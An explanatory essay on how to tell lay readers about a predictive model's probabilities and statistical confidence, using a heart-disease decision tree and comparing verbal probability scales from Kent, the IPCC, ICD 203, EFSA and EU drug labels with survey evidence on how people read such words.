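# Probability Words and Statistical Confidence in Explanations of Model Predictions for Lay Readers

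## What does a lay person need to be told about a model's prediction?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something still unknown, such as whether a patient will develop a disease or a customer will cancel a contract. Many models also return a probability, each based on a certain amount of data. The people who build models read the probability and the amount of data from tables and plots. Lay readers, meaning people without statistical training, mostly get a sentence. The writer of that sentence has to decide what to include and whether to use numbers or probability words, which are words and phrases such as "likely" or "rare" that express how probable or frequent something is.

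For example, Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, trained a decision tree to predict whether a person would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. Their dataset had 2,279 records, each with 13 features, which are recorded facts such as age or daily alcohol intake. The records come from a long-running health study in Busselton, a district of Western Australia. The study surveyed adults on the electoral roll every three years from 1966 to 1981, and about 4,000 people took part in 1978, according to *Busselton Health Study*, a web page of BPMRI, the institute behind the research. Sivaprasad and Reiter cite Knuiman (1998), *Multivariate risk estimation for coronary heart disease*, for their data. Knuiman used follow-up records on the 1978 participants to estimate their risk of hospitalisation or death from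 the disease.

### From the first question to a leaf

A decision tree predicts by putting a case through a sequence of questions. The tree here is trained with CART (classification and regression trees), a standard algorithm that starts with all the training records in one group and picks the question that best separates the people who fell ill from those who did not. It then repeats this within each resulting group until it meets a stopping rule. CART scores a group by its Gini index, the chance of mislabelling a random member by guessing in proportion to the group's mix of outcomes. A group in which one person in ten has the disease scores 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a group whose members all share one outcome scores 0. CART chooses the question that brings the scores closest to 0.

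An imaginary woman of 70 has a ratio of total cholesterol to HDL cholesterol (the "good" kind) outside the normal range, and she drinks less than 68.5 ml of alcohol a day. The first question in the tree is about age. Because she is between 65 and 75, the next question is about her cholesterol ratio, and because that is not normal, the one after it is about alcohol. Her answer leads to a leaf, an end point of the tree. Every case that reaches a given leaf gets the same prediction, which at this leaf is "low risk".

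In training, 19 records ended in that leaf, so its leaf size is 19. The training frequency is the share of those 19 people who had the outcome the leaf predicts, in this case ten years without coronary heart disease. If 18 of them stayed free of the disease (an invented count), the training frequency is 18/19, or about 95%, and the woman's estimated risk is the remaining 5%.

The label is much coarser than the frequency. An ordinary classification tree labels a leaf with whichever outcome the majority of its records had, so "low risk" could describe a leaf where one person in 19 fell ill or one where nine did (47%). Whether 47% is high depends on the base rate, which is the share of all records that had the outcome. *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the Busselton data with 2,874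 records, 90% of them in the low-risk class. Roughly one person in ten therefore developed the disease, so a patient told only "low risk" could in principle face more than four times the average risk without being able to tell.

The woman's 5% describes a group of people between 65 and 75 with an abnormal cholesterol ratio and an alcohol intake below the cut-off, in one Australian district decades ago. Statisticians call the group from which a frequency is computed the reference class. Choosing a different class changes the number, and among all the Busselton records her risk would be about 10%. A patient whose parents both had heart disease may reasonably object that neither group matches her. Sivaprasad and Reiter point out that the data contain no genetic information, and that their tree does not use body mass index although the records include it. Patients who used a prediction tool for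 in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) raised much the same objection.

Lay readers need to be told what a "probability" shown next to a decision tree's leaf measures. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023), which also used the Busselton data, defines a leaf's probability as the number of training records in the leaf divided by the number at the node just above it. This measures how common the path is among patients, not how common the disease is among the people who took that path.

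### Two people at low risk

A man of 50 is in neither the 65 to 75 age band nor the 75 to 90 band. Those two answers are enough to reach a leaf, where the prediction is also "low risk".

| | Man of 50 | Woman of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Not 65–75, not 75–90 | 65–75, cholesterol ratio not normal, under 68.5 ml of alcohol a day |
| Prediction | Low risk | Low risk |
| Leaf size | 1,519 | 19 |
| P-value at the leaf | 0.0 | 0.03 |
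| Accuracy of the whole tree | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Suppose, again with invented counts, that 76 of the 1,519 people in the man's leaf fell ill, and one of the 19 in the woman's. Both then have an estimated risk of about 5%. One more case in the woman's leaf would have doubled her figure to 10.5%, and one fewer would have made it zero. One more case in the man's leaf would have moved his only from 5.00% to 5.07%. The two probabilities are practically equal, but the data fix the man's far more firmly. This firmness is called statistical confidence, and it is separate from how high the probability is.

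The everyday use of "confidence" obscures how much data supports a prediction. When a product displays "the AI is 90% confident", the percentage is the model confidence, the figure a system attaches to its prediction. In a decision tree, 90% could come from nine records out of ten or from 900 out of 1,000, and the display would look the same.

Models other than trees have this problem too. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) fitted the same type of regression model twice to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, once on 40,830 patients and once on a random 500 of them. For one patient, the model built on 500 people gave a risk of 24%, with plausible values from about 8% to 58%. They also quote a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, who recalled a consultant's figure of a "70% chance of survival"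 and now wondered "how reliable that figure could possibly have been". Nobody had told the family whether the 70% was more like the figure from the man's leaf or the woman's.

More data would not remove all the doubt about a prediction. If a model puts the risk of death at 30%, about 30 of 100 similar people will die, and as Riley and colleagues note, nobody can tell a patient which group he or she will be in. Extra records narrow the range around the 30% but do not settle which group a patient will be in. A lay reader who hears only that a prediction is "uncertain" cannot know which of these two uncertainties the speaker means.

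### Putting a number on firmness

An interval replaces the single figure with a range of values that fit the data. For 76 cases in 1,519 records, Wilson's method, a standard one, gives a 95% interval from about 4% to 6%. For one case in 19, it gives about 1% to 25%. The "95%" means that if the method were applied to many fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. With a base rate near 10%, the man's risk is below average throughout his range, while the woman's could be anywhere from a tenth of the average to two and a half times the average.

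A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis is an assumption that the data may contradict, for example that people in this leaf fall ill as often as everybody else. At a base rate of 10%, the probability that all 19 people in a group would stay healthy by chance is 0.9 to the power of 19, or 13.5%. So even if nobody in the small leaf fell ill, that would be weak evidence that its members are safer than average. Among 1,519 people, one would expect about 152 cases at the same base rate, and a count as low as 76 would almost never occur by chance.

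Sivaprasad and Reiter computed the p-values in the table with a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones. They applied it to the match between predicted and observed labels at the leaf, so the results can't be used to answer the question in the example above. They read a value of 0 as 100% confidence in the prediction and a value of 1 as none. That reading may be adequate for ranking leaves, but it is risky to pass on to a patient. The 0.0 is a very small number after rounding, and 0.03 does not make the woman's prediction 97% certain, because a p-value is a probability of data under an assumption, not the probability that she will stay well.

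### One accuracy for everybody

Developers usually quote a model's accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly. They measure it on records that were not used to train the model, since a decision tree tends to do better on its training data. One of the 2023 Busselton trees classified 90.9% of its training records correctly and 85% of 534 other records. The 2024 tree was 92% accurate on 456 test records, which means it classified about 420 of them correctly.

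That figure describes the whole model, so it is the same for the man and the woman, but it mostly measures how well the tree predicts for people like him. The 456 test records are a fifth of the 2,279, which suggests that about 1,823 were left for training. The woman's leaf received 19 of those, or 1%. If the test records spread over the leaves in the same way, only about five of them reached hers. Getting all five wrong instead of all five right would lower the tree's accuracy by about one percentage point.

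The 0.92 is also less impressive than it seems. With 90% of people in the low-risk class, a rule that called everybody low risk would be right about 90% of the time, but it would miss everyone who later fell ill. Accuracy gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight, whereas Sivaprasad and Reiter consider the missed case worse. For this purpose they prefer measures such as the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the model labels low risk, though they concede that it may be harder to interpret. Maruf and colleagues trained their own Busselton tree with a setting that corrects for the rarity of the disease, and it reached an accuracy of 82%. That is lower than the rule's accuracy, but the tree may still be much more useful to someone who is at risk.

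Overall accuracy helps a hospital or a patient decide whether to consult the tool at all, but it does not help the woman judge her own prediction. Maruf and colleagues told participants the tree's overall accuracy but not its accuracy for individual predictions, and they left the effect of adding that to future work.

People disagree about whether she should be told about the 19 records. The member of the sarcoma group thought it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that predictions are uncertain, while accepting that some would rather not know. Riley and colleagues want every clinical model to come with its uncertainty, but they advise against presenting it to every patient by default, because some people already find a plain risk figure hard to understand, and a range around it may cause anxiety or reduce their trust in the doctor. The case for telling a patient is strongest when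 one end of the range would lead to a different choice. In one example from Riley and colleagues, a model puts a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might consider even 10% low enough to skip a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might see that figure and ask for more tests.

### Why designers reach for words

Sivaprasad and Reiter argue that a tool for the public cannot assume its users know the disease or have some training in reading probabilities and graphs, as doctors do. People differ in how they understand percentages and frequencies, and the same number can feel different depending on whether it describes the chance of a good outcome or a bad one. A p-value is even harder to convey. In an earlier paper, which Maruf and colleagues take up, Reiter argued that a good explanation suits its audience, has a narrative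 structure and uses vague language to communicate uncertainty.

Lay readers include more than patients. Maruf and colleagues also wrote explanations for people playing the director of a childcare centre, who wants to know which children will get a place, or a sales representative at a telecommunications company, who wants to know which customers will leave. In the childcare version, children with certain circumstances are "almost certain" to get a priority place, followed by "close to 100%" in brackets.

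Software needs a rule for choosing such phrases, so designers give it a verbal scale, a fixed list of probability words, each tied to a numerical range. If "unlikely" covers 10% to 30%, for example, the program prints "unlikely" for any probability in that range. Two patients with the same probability get the same word, and anyone who has the list can check the word against the data. But such a scale uses only one number. It would print the same word for the man whose 5% risk is based on 1,519 records and the woman whose 5% risk is based on 19, which is why Sivaprasad and Reiter sketch a wording that uses two measures.

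## How have probability words been given numerical ranges?

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), traced the idea of numerical ranges for probability words to a misunderstanding in 1951, when American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the text, what odds the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official had assumed they were much lower. When Kent asked the other board members, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although all had agreed to the same sentence.

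Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then tried to assign numbers to the words. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon gave that up because the evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them anyway. On the second try they began with the numbers and settled on five phrases between certainty and impossibility. Each had a central figure and a margin. For example, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points.

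Kent reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He also banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility". He knew that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a low chance, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent.

The scale never became official. A few colleagues pinned it to their office walls, but others laughed at it or objected that it gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. The list of accepted synonyms kept growing, partly because nobody could overrule a director who had written in his own phrase. "We believe" became a synonym for "probable", meaning about 75%.

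### Scales set by official bodies

Organisations did later impose scales on their authors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has many authors who need to mean the same thing by "likely". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives them a scale of seven terms. US intelligence analysts have to use the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203.

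The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food and animal feed, adapted the IPCC's scale in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018). Drug manufacturers in the European Union describe side effects with five frequency words. The European Commission gives their ranges in *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics* (2009).

Each column below runs from the most probable to the least. Entries on the same row do not correspond to one another.

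| Kent | IPCC | ICD 203 | EFSA | European drug labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty: 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 99–100% | Very common: 10% or more |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Extremely likely: 95–99% | Common: 1% to under 10% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Very likely: 90–95% | Uncommon: 0.1% to under 1% |
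| Chances about even: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Likely: 66–90% | Rare: 0.01% to under 0.1% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Very rare: under 0.01% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Unlikely: 10–33% | |
| Impossibility: 0% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Very unlikely: 5–10% | |
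| | | | Extremely unlikely: 1–5% | |
| | | | Almost impossible: 0–1% | |

Kent's ranges in the table are his central figures plus or minus his margins. IPCC authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The IPCC's scale has changed little. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, noted that the IPCC had not updated its framework for describing uncertainty since 2010, although critics said that authors applied it inconsistently. *Background material*, by Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, prepared for IPCC workshops in February 2026, still cited the 2010 note as the basis for statements about confidence in findings. ODNI has amended ICD 203 since 2015, but the amendments concern analysts' training and the office that handles their complaints, and leave the seven ranges unchanged.

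The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former analyst, criticizes the official framework and proposes four categories instead of seven. The analyst recalled that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the framework. One proposed category is "possible", for 30% to 50%, which is the kind of use Kent wanted to prevent.

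### Nested ranges, separate ranges and gaps

The IPCC's ranges are nested, with "very likely" falling inside "likely", so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both. "Likely" therefore means only that the probability is at least about 66%, which suits an author who can defend a lower limit but nothing more exact. Readers may well take "likely" to rule out 95%, however, because they can reasonably assume that the author would have written "very likely" for a probability that high.

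EFSA's ranges do not overlap, so each probability has one word, except at the boundaries. A program that picks words from a nested scale needs an additional rule, such as choosing the narrowest range that contains the number. With that rule, "likely" in the IPCC's main list narrows to 66–90%, the same range EFSA gives it.

Nested ranges let a single term cover the wide interval of a prediction based on little data. The woman of 70 and the man of 50 from the heart-disease tree had practically the same estimated risk, but her interval ran from about 1% to 25% and his from about 4% to 6%. "Unlikely" (0–33%) covers her whole interval, and "very unlikely" (0–10%) covers his. No single term on EFSA's scale covers hers. But a patient who compared "unlikely" with "very unlikely" would probably conclude that her risk was higher than his, when the difference is that less is known about hers.

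Some scales leave gaps between phrases. Kent had no phrase for 15%, which lies between "almost certainly not" and "probably not", or for 61%. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) describes a scale from Britain's Defence Intelligence on which "highly unlikely" stops at 10% and "unlikely" begins at 15%. A human analyst can round a judgement up or down, but a program needs a rule for values that fall in a gap. If the woman's leaf had contained one more case, her risk would have been 10.5%, and the British scale would have had no phrase for it.

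In ICD 203, neighbouring ranges share their end points, so exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The IPCC treats its boundaries as fuzzy, so an author may call a 65% probability "likely" even though that range starts at 66%. This makes sense for expert judgement, but software that assigns the words needs exact boundaries.

A scale's symmetry also matters. On ICD 203, a 70% chance of staying healthy is "likely" and the matching 30% chance of falling ill is "unlikely", so a writer can describe either outcome without contradiction. Kent's scale is asymmetrical in places. For example, an 85% chance is "probable", but the matching 15% chance falls in a gap between terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise IPCC authors to consider stating the chances of both outcomes, such as dying and surviving.

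### How many words?

More words allow finer distinctions, but only if the underlying numbers are precise enough to support them. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief doubts that anybody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and Kent gave up his 11 phrases for much the same reason. A decision tree differs in that its precision can vary from leaf to leaf, so ICD 203's seven words can be too coarse for one prediction and too fine for another. The man's interval overlaps two of their ranges, while the woman's overlaps three, from "almost no chance" to "unlikely".

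ICD 203 gives two synonymous phrases for each range, so 60% may be "likely" or "probable". ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets, and a document that mixes them must carry a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same. Without the disclaimer, a reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may look for a difference that the author did not intend. A program that varies its wording to sound more natural could cause the same confusion.

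The scales also differ in how they distribute their words. The IPCC and ICD 203 spread theirs over the whole range from 0% to 100%. On European drug labels, four of the five words describe frequencies below 10%, and each of the middle three covers a tenfold range. This is useful for drugs, where the difference between one case in 200 and one in 20,000 matters a great deal. Both would be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's main list. However, the drug scale is less precise for high frequencies, since "very common" describes both a side effect that affects one person in eight and one that affects seven in eight.

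### Two numbers on five scales

Suppose a model gives a customer a 60% probability of cancelling a contract. "About as likely as not" is the only one of the IPCC's seven terms whose range includes 60%, and EFSA's scale gives the same term. In ICD 203, cancelling is "likely", which covers 55% to 80%. Kent's only term for it would be "chances about even", whose range has an upper limit of 60%.

The disagreement arises because the middle category spans 33 percentage points for the IPCC and 10 for ICD 203. A climate scientist who read "likely" in an intelligence report would infer a probability of at least 66%, which is wrong here, and an intelligence analyst might take the IPCC's phrase to mean very close to 50%. Both would be applying their own organisation's definitions correctly. The IPCC's optional "more likely than not" would avoid the problem in this case, though it means only that the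 probability is above 50%.

If a drug gives 4% of patients a headache, a headache is a "common" side effect on a European label, because 4% lies between 1% and 10%. The IPCC's term for a 4% probability is "very unlikely", or the optional "extremely unlikely". EFSA's term is also "extremely unlikely", Kent's is "almost certainly not", and ICD 203's is "almost no chance" or "remote".

"Common" and "almost no chance" sound like opposites but can describe the same risk. "Common" describes how often something happens in a group, while "almost no chance" describes the prospects of one patient. A pharmacist who supplies the drug to 1,000 people can expect about 40 of them to get a headache, so headaches are a familiar event to the pharmacist even though each patient is unlikely to get one. A leaf in a decision tree supports both kinds of statement, since the data are counts in a group and the prediction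 is about one person. The writer could truthfully tell the man of 50 either that heart disease is common among people like him or that he is very unlikely to get it, and the choice would probably affect how he felt about the result.

Frequency words are defined no more consistently than probability words. A 2008 guide to informed consent from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga defines "rare" as less than 1%, so a side effect in one person in 200 would be "rare" there but "uncommon" on a European label. The guide also mixes the two kinds of word on one scale, which starts with "likely" (more than 50%) and continues with "frequent", "occasional" and "rare".

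On any scale with fixed boundaries, a tiny change in the data can also change the word. The man's risk, from 76 invented cases among 1,519 people, is 5.003%, just inside "very unlikely" on ICD 203. With 75 cases it would have been 4.94%, or "almost no chance". In the woman's leaf, one more case would have doubled the risk without changing the phrase. A change of word is therefore a poor guide to how much a prediction has changed.

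### Ranges taken from what people mean

Small groups of experts wrote most of these scales, usually without testing what the words meant to anyone else. Early evidence that this could go wrong came from a survey in Kent's time, reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. An alternative is to ask people what each word means and then set the boundaries where they cause the least misunderstanding.

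Ho and colleagues set numerical ranges for the four terms that appear most often in IPCC reports. They used answers from 331 to 352 Americans per term, taken from an international survey. Participants saw each term without a surrounding sentence and gave the lowest and highest probabilities it could stand for, along with their best estimate. The researchers discarded answers in which the best estimate lay outside the person's own limits. They then set the boundaries of the ranges in two ways.

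One method uses only people's best estimates, which the researchers call peak values. They rounded these to the nearest five points and counted how many people had chosen each value for "very unlikely" and how many for "unlikely". Plotted on one chart, the counts form two overlapping humps, and the boundary between the two terms, or cut point, is where the humps cross. People chose values below the cut point more often for "very unlikely" and values above it more often for "unlikely".

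The other method uses all three answers to draw a membership function, a curve that shows how well a word fits each probability in one person's judgement. A value of 1 means that the word fits perfectly and 0 that it does not fit at all. Ho and colleagues assumed a triangle. If L is a person's lower limit, B the best estimate and U the upper limit, the membership of a probability p is

- (p − L) / (B − L) for p between L and B,
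- (U − p) / (U − B) for p between B and U,
- 0 everywhere else.

For example, a reader might take "unlikely" to run from 10% to 40%, with a best estimate of 25%, and "very unlikely" to run from 0% to 20%, with a best estimate of 10%. At 20%, "unlikely" has a membership of (20 − 10) / (25 − 10), or about 0.67, and "very unlikely" has a membership of 0, so "unlikely" is clearly the better word. At 12%, "very unlikely" is better, with a membership of 0.8 compared with 0.13 for "unlikely". The two memberships are equal at 16%, where both are 0.4, and this is the reader's cut point.

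A scale for the public needs the same cut point for everyone, so the researchers averaged all participants' curves before finding the crossing. For example, a second reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 0% to 15%, with a best estimate of 5%, and "unlikely" to mean 10% to 50%, with a best estimate of 30%. Averaging the two readers' curves would move the crossing from 16% to just under 15%. With the American participants' real answers, the crossing was at 15%.

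| Term | IPCC | From peak values | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The participants' "very likely" covers a much wider range than the IPCC's. More surprisingly, their "likely" begins at 40%, though few people would call something likely if it probably won't happen. This seems to be a by-product of the method. Participants had no term for the middle and had to assign every probability to one of four words, so "unlikely" and "likely" divided the middle between them. A prediction tool that used this scale would label a 42% risk "likely". Adding a phrase such as "about as likely as not" should solve this, but it would also move the neighbouring cut points.

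### Does a constructed scale do better?

Ho and colleagues tested their ranges on people from Britain and Australia, whose answers had not been used to set them. These participants had read sentences from an IPCC report, with the IPCC's table available, and had given a best estimate for the probability term in each sentence. In the British sample, 27% of the estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges, 44% within those of the peak-value scale and 50% within those of the membership scale. The Australian figures were 25%, 41% and 45%.

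Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives average scores of 40% and 43% for the two new scales, which are too low to be averages of the figures in its table, and the published interval around the IPCC's Australian score does not contain that score. Even so, the lowest figure for either new scale is well above the highest for the IPCC's scale.

Little of the membership scale's gain comes from its ranges being wider and therefore easier to hit. The IPCC's four ranges are on average about 22 points wide, so a person answering completely at random would be inside the right one about 22% of the time, compared with 25% on the membership scale. That is a difference of about 3 points, while the real scores rose by 20 or more. The IPCC's ranges also matched these readers poorly, since their answers fell inside the right range only slightly more often than random answers would have.

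A second study asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. Joining the 11 ratings for a phrase gives its membership function without assuming that the function is triangular. The researchers then tested the resulting scale on 27 British analysts. Its ranges contained 79% of their judgements, compared with 56% for Britain's Defence Intelligence scale and 53% for the American scale, which uses the ranges in ICD 203.

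The gain over ICD 203 is less solid than it appears. The 53% appears to include a score for "realistic possibility", which is not on the American scale. Without it, the average is 60%. Much of the remaining gap comes from the two phrases at the ends of the scale: "remote" (1–5%) scored zero and "almost certain" (95–99%) scored 12%. If the British analysts also rated in steps of ten, hardly any of their answers could have fallen in those ranges, whatever they thought the phrases meant. When the researchers dropped these two phrases, ICD 203's ranges scored 81% and the membership scale 79%. All of these averages assume a score of 100% for "even chance".

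So asking people clearly improved on the IPCC's ranges among the general public, but among analysts it improved little or not at all on ICD 203 in the middle of the scale. The second study also found that the Canadians hardly distinguished "very likely" from "almost certainly", or "very unlikely" from "remote chance", and the curves for each pair practically coincided. A designer has no good reason to put a cut point between two words with the same curve, and a scale with fewer words may work just as well.

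### Words as points on a line

*Talking Probabilities* (Renooij and Witteman, 1999) presents a scale with words on it for use in building belief networks, which are models that connect uncertain facts, such as diseases and test results, through tables of probabilities. When there is too little data to fill the tables, experts have to supply the numbers, sometimes hundreds of them, and many are reluctant to do so. The scale lets them start with words.

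Researchers built one scale of probability words from the way people use them. They had people list the probability expressions they normally used, had people rank the common ones, and then used comparisons between pairs of expressions to work out how far apart they were. The resulting scale has seven expressions. "Impossible" is at 0 and "certain" at 100, with "fifty-fifty" halfway between them. In the lower half, "improbable" is at 15 and "uncertain" at 25, and in the upper half, "expected" is at 75 and "probable" at 85. "Almost" can be added to "certain" and "impossible".

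Each word on this scale marks a point, not a range, so the scale needs no cut points. An expert who thinks something is slightly less than "probable" can make a mark at 82. The words help the expert find the right region of the scale, and the network uses the number.

The scale is harder to use in reverse, when a program has to pick a word for a number, because the nearest word can be misleading. For 60%, the nearest word is "fifty-fifty", which is 10 points away, while "expected" is 15 away. For 4%, it is "impossible", or at best "almost impossible", because 4 is closer to 0 than to 15. A patient with a 4% risk of a heart attack should not be told either. The scale works for experts because they can mark a point between two words, which a program cannot do when it prints a single word. The original expressions were also Dutch, and "uncertain" is an odd English word for 25%, since most people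 would also use it for 50% or 60%.

### What a constructed scale leaves in place

Averaging finds the boundary that suits a group best, but the group's members still disagree. Even on the scale that worked best for the public, half of the British estimates and more than half of the Australian ones fell outside the range for the word. No other set of boundaries would have included everyone, because people disagree about what a word like "likely" means. Kent similarly admitted in 1964 that a writer may work hard to be exact and still have readers who take in only the general idea.

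A word's range also depends on the other words in the scale. If a designer removes "very unlikely", "unlikely" has to cover those probabilities too. In the two studies by Ho and colleagues, "very likely" began at 75% on the four-word scale for the public and covered 80% to 90% on the longer scale for analysts. A reader who sees one sentence on a screen does not know which other words the program could have used.

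The meaning of a probability word also depends on the subject. Ho and colleagues point out that people may read "unlikely" differently for a side effect of an ordinary painkiller than for a side effect of an experimental treatment for a fatal disease. They add that readers tend to take a phrase as less extreme than the writer intended, and to interpret it in favour of the conclusion they already prefer. Numbers can be ambiguous too, since "30%" can mean exactly, about, at least or at most 30%.

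They advise building a separate scale for each application, with people from its intended audience. For the heart-disease tree, that would mean asking patients, rather than climate readers or intelligence officers, for the lowest, highest and best figures they attach to "unlikely" when it refers to their own risk of heart disease.

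## What do lay readers take the words to mean?

Researchers have been asking people to put numbers on probability words since the 1960s. The average answers for "unlikely" are fairly similar from one study to the next, but individual readers' answers vary widely. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) collects studies of lay people reading health information in English. Across six of these studies, the average reading of "unlikely" was about 18%. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) tabulates the answers to an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in which 5,174 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. The median answer for "unlikely" was 20%.

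The man of 50 and the woman of 70 from the heart-disease tree both had an estimated risk of about 5%. A program that follows the IPCC's scale could show either of them the message "you are unlikely to develop heart disease", because "unlikely" on that scale covers everything from 0% to 33%. A typical reader would take this to mean a risk three or four times the estimate.

The quiz did not include "rare", "uncommon" or "common", and it used "could happen" and "highly likely" instead of the health studies' "possible" and "very likely". The last column below leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the answers.

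| Word | Average in health studies | Lowest and highest study average | Quiz median | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | | |
| Uncommon | 18% | 13–23% | | |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | 40% ("could happen") | 15–60% |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | | |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | 75% | 60–85% |
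| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 90% ("highly likely") | 75–95% |

Four of the health studies also reported the range of individual answers, which ran from 0% to 85% for "unlikely" and from 0% to 80% for "rare". Some of the most extreme answers are probably mistakes. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* excluded answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, partly because some people may have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". But mistakes can't explain the last column of the table, because even without the extremes, one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%.

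Readers' interpretations differ most from official definitions for the frequency words on European drug labels. A "rare" side effect officially means one that affects at most one patient in 1,000, but people read the word as about one in ten, 100 times the official upper limit. "Common" officially means 1% to 10%, but people read it as 59%. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of readers on average gave a number outside the official range, and they did worst on the words for the rarest events.

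### What "very" and "un-" do

Mosteller and Youtz derived a rule for such additions. In Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, they compiled average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mostly of students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. A modifier such as "very", or a negation such as "un-", roughly halves the distance to the nearest end of the scale. If people read the original phrase as x%, then

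- "very" turns a high-probability phrase into 100 − (100 − x) / 2,
- "very" turns a low-probability phrase into x / 2,
- a negation turns a high-probability phrase into (100 − x) / 2.

The rule still works quite well on the 2026 quiz. The average for "likely" was 72.6%, so "highly likely" should be 86.3%, and its average was 85.3%. "Unlikely" should be 13.7%, but its average was higher, at 19.0%. Halving 19.0% gives 9.5% for "highly unlikely", very close to the observed 9.2%.

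"Very common" is an exception. It averaged 60% in the health studies, barely more than "common", although the rule predicts 79%. That average comes from only three studies, which differed a lot, but it is a reason not to rely on patients noticing "very" before a frequency word. "Very unlikely" is clearly a better choice than "unlikely" for the man and the woman. The quiz median for "highly unlikely" was exactly 5%.

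### The same order, different numbers

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 publications on 35 phrases, excluding frequency words. The average interpretations are spread evenly over the scale, from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite".

The pooled average of 7% for "impossible" seems too high, and Mosteller and Youtz put the word at 1%. Careless answers can easily distort an average near the end of a scale, because here they can be 50 points too high but not 50 points too low. The pooled average is also imprecise, with a standard error of 3.6 points. That implies a 95% interval from about 0% to 14%, so the two results don't really conflict.

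People in different places tend to rank probability words in the same order. Vogel and colleagues cite a study of 23 phrases in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked them in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, found the same pattern when they compared seven expressions with the results of an earlier study.

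Kucharski's quiz directly tested how people order the phrases. Before giving any numbers, participants saw pairs of phrases and chose the one that conveyed a higher probability. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that nobody chose "almost no chance" over "will happen", but participants split almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen". Anthropic's model Claude later analysed the same data without human steering in *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026). It ranked the phrases from the pairwise choices alone, and the rank correlation with the order by median percentage was 0.995, where 1 would mean identical orders.

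The order of the words is reliable only when their meanings are far apart. In 473 direct comparisons, people ranked "likely" above "probable" just 53% of the time. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz had also found, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, that phrases built on "likely" and "probable" were numerically synonymous. People also contradict themselves more often when two phrases are close in meaning. Their choices between phrases agreed with their own percentages 99% of the time when those percentages differed by more than 40 points, but 73% of the time when the gap was under five points.

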